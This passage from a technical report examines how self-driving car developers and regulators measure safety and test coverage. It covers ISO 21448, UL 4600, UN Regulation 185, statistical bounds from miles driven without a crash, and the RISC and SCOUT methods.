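| Many cars needing remote help at once (Waymo, 2025) | Partly: it mentions one operator supervising several vehicles |
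| Floodwater (Waymo, 2026) | Yes |
| Roadworks missing from the map (Waymo, 2026) | Yes |
| Glare and poor visibility (Tesla, 2021–2026) | Yes |

Floods, roadworks and glare were therefore on a public list years before these failures. With a good checklist, engineers would have known to test for them, but not what the car should do when it met them. In San Antonio, Waymo's software detected the water, but the car drove on. Koopman and Fratrik say that getting every item on the list right would not be enough to establish safety.

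### Hazards that nobody knows about yet

ISO 21448, first released in 2019 and revised in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It covers what engineers call the safety of the intended functionality. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, explains that it focuses on performance limitations rather than faults, and that developers search repeatedly for the events that trigger them. The standard divides scenarios into four groups, illustrated here with Waymo's cars:

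| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian on a crosswalk in daylight, which the car has handled many times | Deep water on a fast road, after the San Antonio incident and before the software fix |
| Unknown | A strange vehicle that nobody has tested but that the car would handle well | A wrong answer from remote assistance about a loading school bus, if nobody had considered it before January 2026 |

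Testing moves scenarios from the unknown groups to the known ones. The developer then either fixes the system so that it handles a known unsafe scenario safely or removes that scenario from the ODD. The developer aims to make both the known and unknown unsafe groups small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

These groups help organise the work, but they need regular checking. A software update can make a known safe scenario unsafe again, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses. It also matters who knows about a scenario. Uber's operators in Tempe had met jaywalkers, but the engineers' motion model still did not include crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

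Rabe points out that ISO 21448 lacks explicit support for managing datasets. An engineer can follow its process and identify night rain as a hazard, but the standard doesn't specify how many recordings of night rain the training set should contain.

The American safety organisation UL first published UL 4600 in 2020, with Koopman as its main author. The standard requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. An assessor examines whether the argument has gaps and whether the evidence supports it. The standard does not set a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

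A safety case can be wrong, so UL 4600 also requires measurements that could show a claim to be false while the cars are in service. Suppose a developer claims that its cars stay stopped for loading school buses. It could count how many times they pass a bus per 1,000 encounters and set a limit above which it must re-examine the claim. Waymo found its school bus defect similarly, by analysing a rise in the number of its cars passing buses. Such a count can reveal a failure well before anyone is hurt, but only if someone has decided to count that kind of failure, so the developer also needs a log of surprises that fit none of its claims.

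### The UN regulation in late 2026

Much of this approach will soon become law in many countries. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries adopted the same requirements under two agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that covers the United States, Canada and China but does not require members to accept each other's approvals.

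Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. In June, UN News (2026) had given a much shorter wait of "roughly one month".

The American timetable is less certain. Each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start putting the global rule into its national regulations, but can give written notice if it finds it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027.

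Manufacturers will have to describe the ODD in much the same terms as ISO 34503. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global rule, mentions geographic limits, road characteristics, weather and lighting, and other road users. Manufacturers will also have to show that their tests cover this ODD. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes Regulation 185, which requires the safety case to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". The tests must include conditions at and beyond the ODD's boundaries.

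The paragraphs of the regulation that Foretellix quotes treat real-world driving as one of three sources of coverage, along with simulation and track tests, and require the three together to support the safety case. Miles driven can therefore count as evidence, but a manufacturer has to show which conditions they included. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that miles are not evidence under the regulation, but the paragraphs it quotes do not support that conclusion.

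Under the regulation, the manufacturer proposes the measure of coverage and its target. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. This is sensible because no single test would suit both a campus shuttle and a freeway lorry. But two approval authorities could easily disagree about what "reasonable" coverage means.

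The drafting countries are still working on these problems. In November 2026 they had a guidance document ready to help authorities apply the rules consistently. A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision. Japan has proposed discussing end-to-end systems separately, because investigators may find it hard to trace a crash to a cause inside a single large network.

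### What miles without an event can show

A developer may have driven a long way without a certain kind of crash. By the same formula as for Tesla's injury-free miles, the chance of no such crash in n miles is e^(−rn), where r is the rate per mile. The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that would give this result only 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

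If a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a fatal crash, we can therefore conclude only that its fatal crash rate is probably below 3 per 100 million miles. To show that the rate is below 1 per 100 million, the fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's fleet was driving in autumn 2025, this would take almost three years, and the company would have changed its software many times by then.

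Uber's experience in Tempe shows how weak a clean record can be. Its cars had travelled the test route about 50,000 times before the crash. If each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop, they had driven 560,000 miles there without killing anyone. The upper bound is:

3 / 560,000 ≈ 1 death per 190,000 miles

American roads have a little more than one death per 100 million miles, so Uber's record was compatible with a system hundreds of times as dangerous as ordinary traffic. The cars had human operators, so even this bound applied to the operators and software together.

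The bound also depends on selection, because it applies only to the mix of conditions in which the fleet drove those n miles. If the cars stayed in the depot during storms, a million miles without a flood incident does not bound how often they would drive into deep water in one.

### The chance of a new kind of surprise

A log of surprises contains information about the ones that have not happened yet. Suppose a developer has recorded N surprises and sorted them into kinds. The Good–Turing estimate, which the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed, gives the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind:

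P(new kind) ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / N

To derive it, let p be the share of all surprises that belong to one particular kind. The chance of seeing that kind exactly once among N surprises is N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1). Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number seen exactly once. Dividing the sum by N leaves:

sum over kinds of p × (1 − p)^(N−1)

Each term is the chance that a given kind of surprise is absent from the first N − 1 surprises and then appears in the next one. The sum is therefore the chance that the next surprise after N − 1 is of a new kind, which is almost the same as the chance after N.

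Suppose a fleet records 200 surprises in 10 million miles, and 60 kinds appear exactly once. The next surprise has about a 60 / 200 = 30% chance of being a new kind. The fleet can expect 60 / 10 million new kinds per mile, or six per million miles. If it keeps driving in the same conditions and the number of kinds seen once hardly falls, its engineers are still far from a complete list.

The estimate depends on how the engineers define a kind of surprise. A mattress, a ladder and a plastic chair in the road could be three kinds seen once each or one kind seen three times. Merging them lowers the estimate without making the road safer. A sensible rule is to group surprises only if the same fix would deal with all of them.

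The surprises also need to be independent. Seven Waymo cars running the same software drove into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area on the same day. If the company logged seven surprises instead of one, N would rise and the estimate would fall, even though the incidents revealed only one gap. The log also omits surprises that nobody notices.

### Two long tails with the same total risk

Koopman compares two imaginary systems to show why fixing every observed failure may achieve very little. The first has 10 hazards, each of which the car meets once per million miles, and the second has 100,000 hazards, each of which it meets once per 10 billion miles. Both systems meet a hazard about once every 100,000 miles, so their failure rates look the same. Suppose each fleet drives 10 million miles and its engineers then perfectly fix every hazard they have seen.

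The chance that the fleet has met a given hazard is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the expected number of encounters with that hazard in 10 million miles. For the first system, m is 10, and for the second it is 0.001.

| | 10 common hazards | 100,000 rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surprises in 10 million miles | 100 | 100 |
| Different hazards seen | 10 | about 100 |
| Hazards seen exactly once | almost none | about 100 |
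| Risk removed by the repairs | 99.995% | 0.1% |
| Distance between surprises afterwards | about 2 billion miles | about 100,100 miles |

The engineers of the second system have made ten times as many repairs but removed almost none of the risk. They would need about 6.9 billion miles to remove half of it this way. Even the 271 million miles in Waymo's safety comparison would have revealed only 2.7% of the hazards.

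Both teams start with the same failure rate, but the Good–Turing estimate distinguishes them before they make any repairs. The first team has seen almost every hazard several times, so the chance that its next hazard will be of a new kind is close to zero. The second team's next hazard will almost certainly be new, because it has seen nearly all of its hazards exactly once.

Real roads lie between these two cases. Waymo's cars have repeatedly met closed lanes and stopped school buses, so those belong to the common part of the tail. An elephant on a city street belongs to the rare part. The assumption of perfect repairs is optimistic, since the cars' problems with closed lanes and school buses continued after a software update.

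The comparison also assumes that each hazard needs its own repair, which is too pessimistic. A car that slows down for any unidentified object near its lane can handle a mattress, a ladder and an escaped animal without recognising any of them. If such a rule dealt with 60% of the 100,000 rare hazards, it would remove as much risk as repairing hazards one by one would after 9.2 billion miles of driving. Developers therefore have good reason to work on cautious general behaviour when their logs contain mostly new kinds of surprise. The drawback is more false alarms, as with puddles and fog.

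### Recent ways to measure and improve coverage

Developers cannot wait for billions of miles of driving, so they also choose tests deliberately. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a method for finding failures with a limited testing budget. Engineers list risky conditions and weight each one by how severe a failure would be, how often the condition occurs, how hard it is to detect and how likely people are to rely on the system too much. An image's risk score is the sum of the weights of the conditions it contains. Engineers then examine the images with the highest scores.

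Hüger, who works at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, asked the language model GPT-5.5 to suggest conditions that matter for detecting pedestrians. After reviewing the suggestions, Hüger used six of them to choose 200 images from a set of 1,000.

| Condition | Weight | Share of all 1,000 images | Share of the 200 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person close to a vehicle, and so perhaps hidden | 0.23 | 12.2% | 61.0% |
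| Night or low light | 0.19 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 24.9% | 83.0% |
| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0% |
| Dense crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 10.0% | 10.5% |

Of the chosen images, 98.5% contained a critical failure, compared with 34.0% of 200 images picked at random and 35.0% of those picked by a simple set of rules. Most of this difference follows from the definition of a critical failure, which counts a missed pedestrian only if the image contains at least one of the six conditions. Because 634 of the 1,000 images contain none of these conditions, an average of only 36.6% of the images in a random sample would count as critical failures even if the detector missed someone in every image.

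A random sample of 200 should include about 73 images with a listed condition. If Hüger's did, the 68 critical failures make up about 93% of those images, and choosing by risk raised this figure only to 98.5%. The detector was also a very small model that missed 95.5% of all pedestrians in the random sample, so failures were easy to find. A test with a better detector would show more clearly whether the weights help engineers find failures they would otherwise overlook.

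The method has a more serious weakness because three of the conditions (small pedestrians, crowds and people close to vehicles) depend on a detector's output. If that detector finds nobody in an image, the image cannot get any of these labels, even if the street is full of people. Hüger acknowledges that the labels may share failures with the detector under test. Waymo's rules for finding rare events have the same weakness.

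RISC's most useful feature may be that it also requires engineers to state which conditions have too few examples. The pool contained only two night images and three with glare. The method chose both night images but none with glare, because glare alone has a lower weight than a small pedestrian. Readers can see from the table that the 98.5% provides almost no evidence about darkness or glare. Reserving a few places for each condition would help, and Hüger suggests such quotas for future work.

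RISC helps engineers choose among images, while SCOUT measures which traffic conflicts a large collection of driving scenes contains. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) looked for 68 types of conflict in 90,000 scenes from the self-driving vehicles of the American company Nuro. The conflict types, such as one vehicle turning across another's path, came from a large American study of human driving.

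A person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label one scene, so the researchers used a mostly automatic program, designed by experts, to label 10,000 scenes. They used these labels to train a large model that interprets images and text, which then labelled the other 80,000. Finally, they trained SCOUT, a much smaller network, to reproduce the large model's labels from numerical descriptions that the vehicle's software had already calculated.

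| | Large model | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reported conflicts that were correct | 86% | 82% |
| Share of real conflicts found | 82% | 79% |
| F1 score, which combines the two | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Time per scene | 69.4 seconds | 7.3 seconds |

SCOUT is nearly ten times as fast and only slightly less accurate, so a company could check far more of its recordings. But the published scores are averages over groups of conflicts and do not show how well it finds the rarest types. Suppose one type occurs in 90 of the 90,000 scenes, and SCOUT finds 79% of those but also wrongly reports it in 1% of the others. It would report about 970 examples, 899 of them wrong. A developer would conclude that its data covered this conflict well even though real examples were scarce.

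The choice of conflict types also limits the result. Yildiz and colleagues left out the single-driver group, which includes running off the road and, in the standard American crash codes, collisions with pedestrians. A dataset could therefore contain plenty of examples of all 68 types and still have too few conflicts with pedestrians.

### Why coverage depends on a written list

Coverage measures such as these need a denominator:

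coverage = listed conditions with enough tests / all listed conditions

Coverage is the share of listed conditions that have been tested well, so it leaves out any condition that nobody listed. Suppose a developer lists 50 conditions and has tested 48 of them well, which gives 96% coverage. During the next year its cars encounter ten conditions that weren't on the list, and engineers add them. Until those are tested well, coverage is 48 / 60, or 80%, even though the cars are no more dangerous than before and the developer knows more about the road.

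This gives a manufacturer with a fixed coverage target a reason to keep its list short. Regulators who apply Regulation 185 could reduce that incentive by asking how the list has changed as well as how much of it the tests cover. If a list has not grown after a year in a new city, it is more likely that the engineers have not been looking for omissions than that they anticipated everything.

Dividing the conditions more finely creates more combinations than engineers can test. An ODD with ten attributes and four possible values for each has 4^10, or about a million, combinations. Engineers can instead test every pair of values from different attributes. There are 720 such pairs and each test contains 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can be enough. Failures that need three factors at once may still go undetected. Koopman and Fratrik warn that a combination can be dangerous even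 when the car handles each part of it well.

A more exact description can even lead a developer to discard useful evidence. Rabe proposes to write the ODD as a formal set of scenarios, match every recording to it, and discard recordings that are not needed to represent it. This would make gaps easy to find and training cheaper. But if the description has no entry for electric scooters, the procedure could discard recordings whose only unusual feature is a scooter rider. Before discarding anything, a developer should have people examine a random sample of the recordings that match no scenario, since these are the most likely to show what the description omits.

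Software can group recordings by similarity without a written list of conditions. The groups depend on what the cars recorded and which features the software's neural network learned to distinguish, so a type of event absent from the recordings still has no group. Driving somewhere new, or asking people who use the road differently, can add conditions that the engineers had not thought of and the cars had not recorded.
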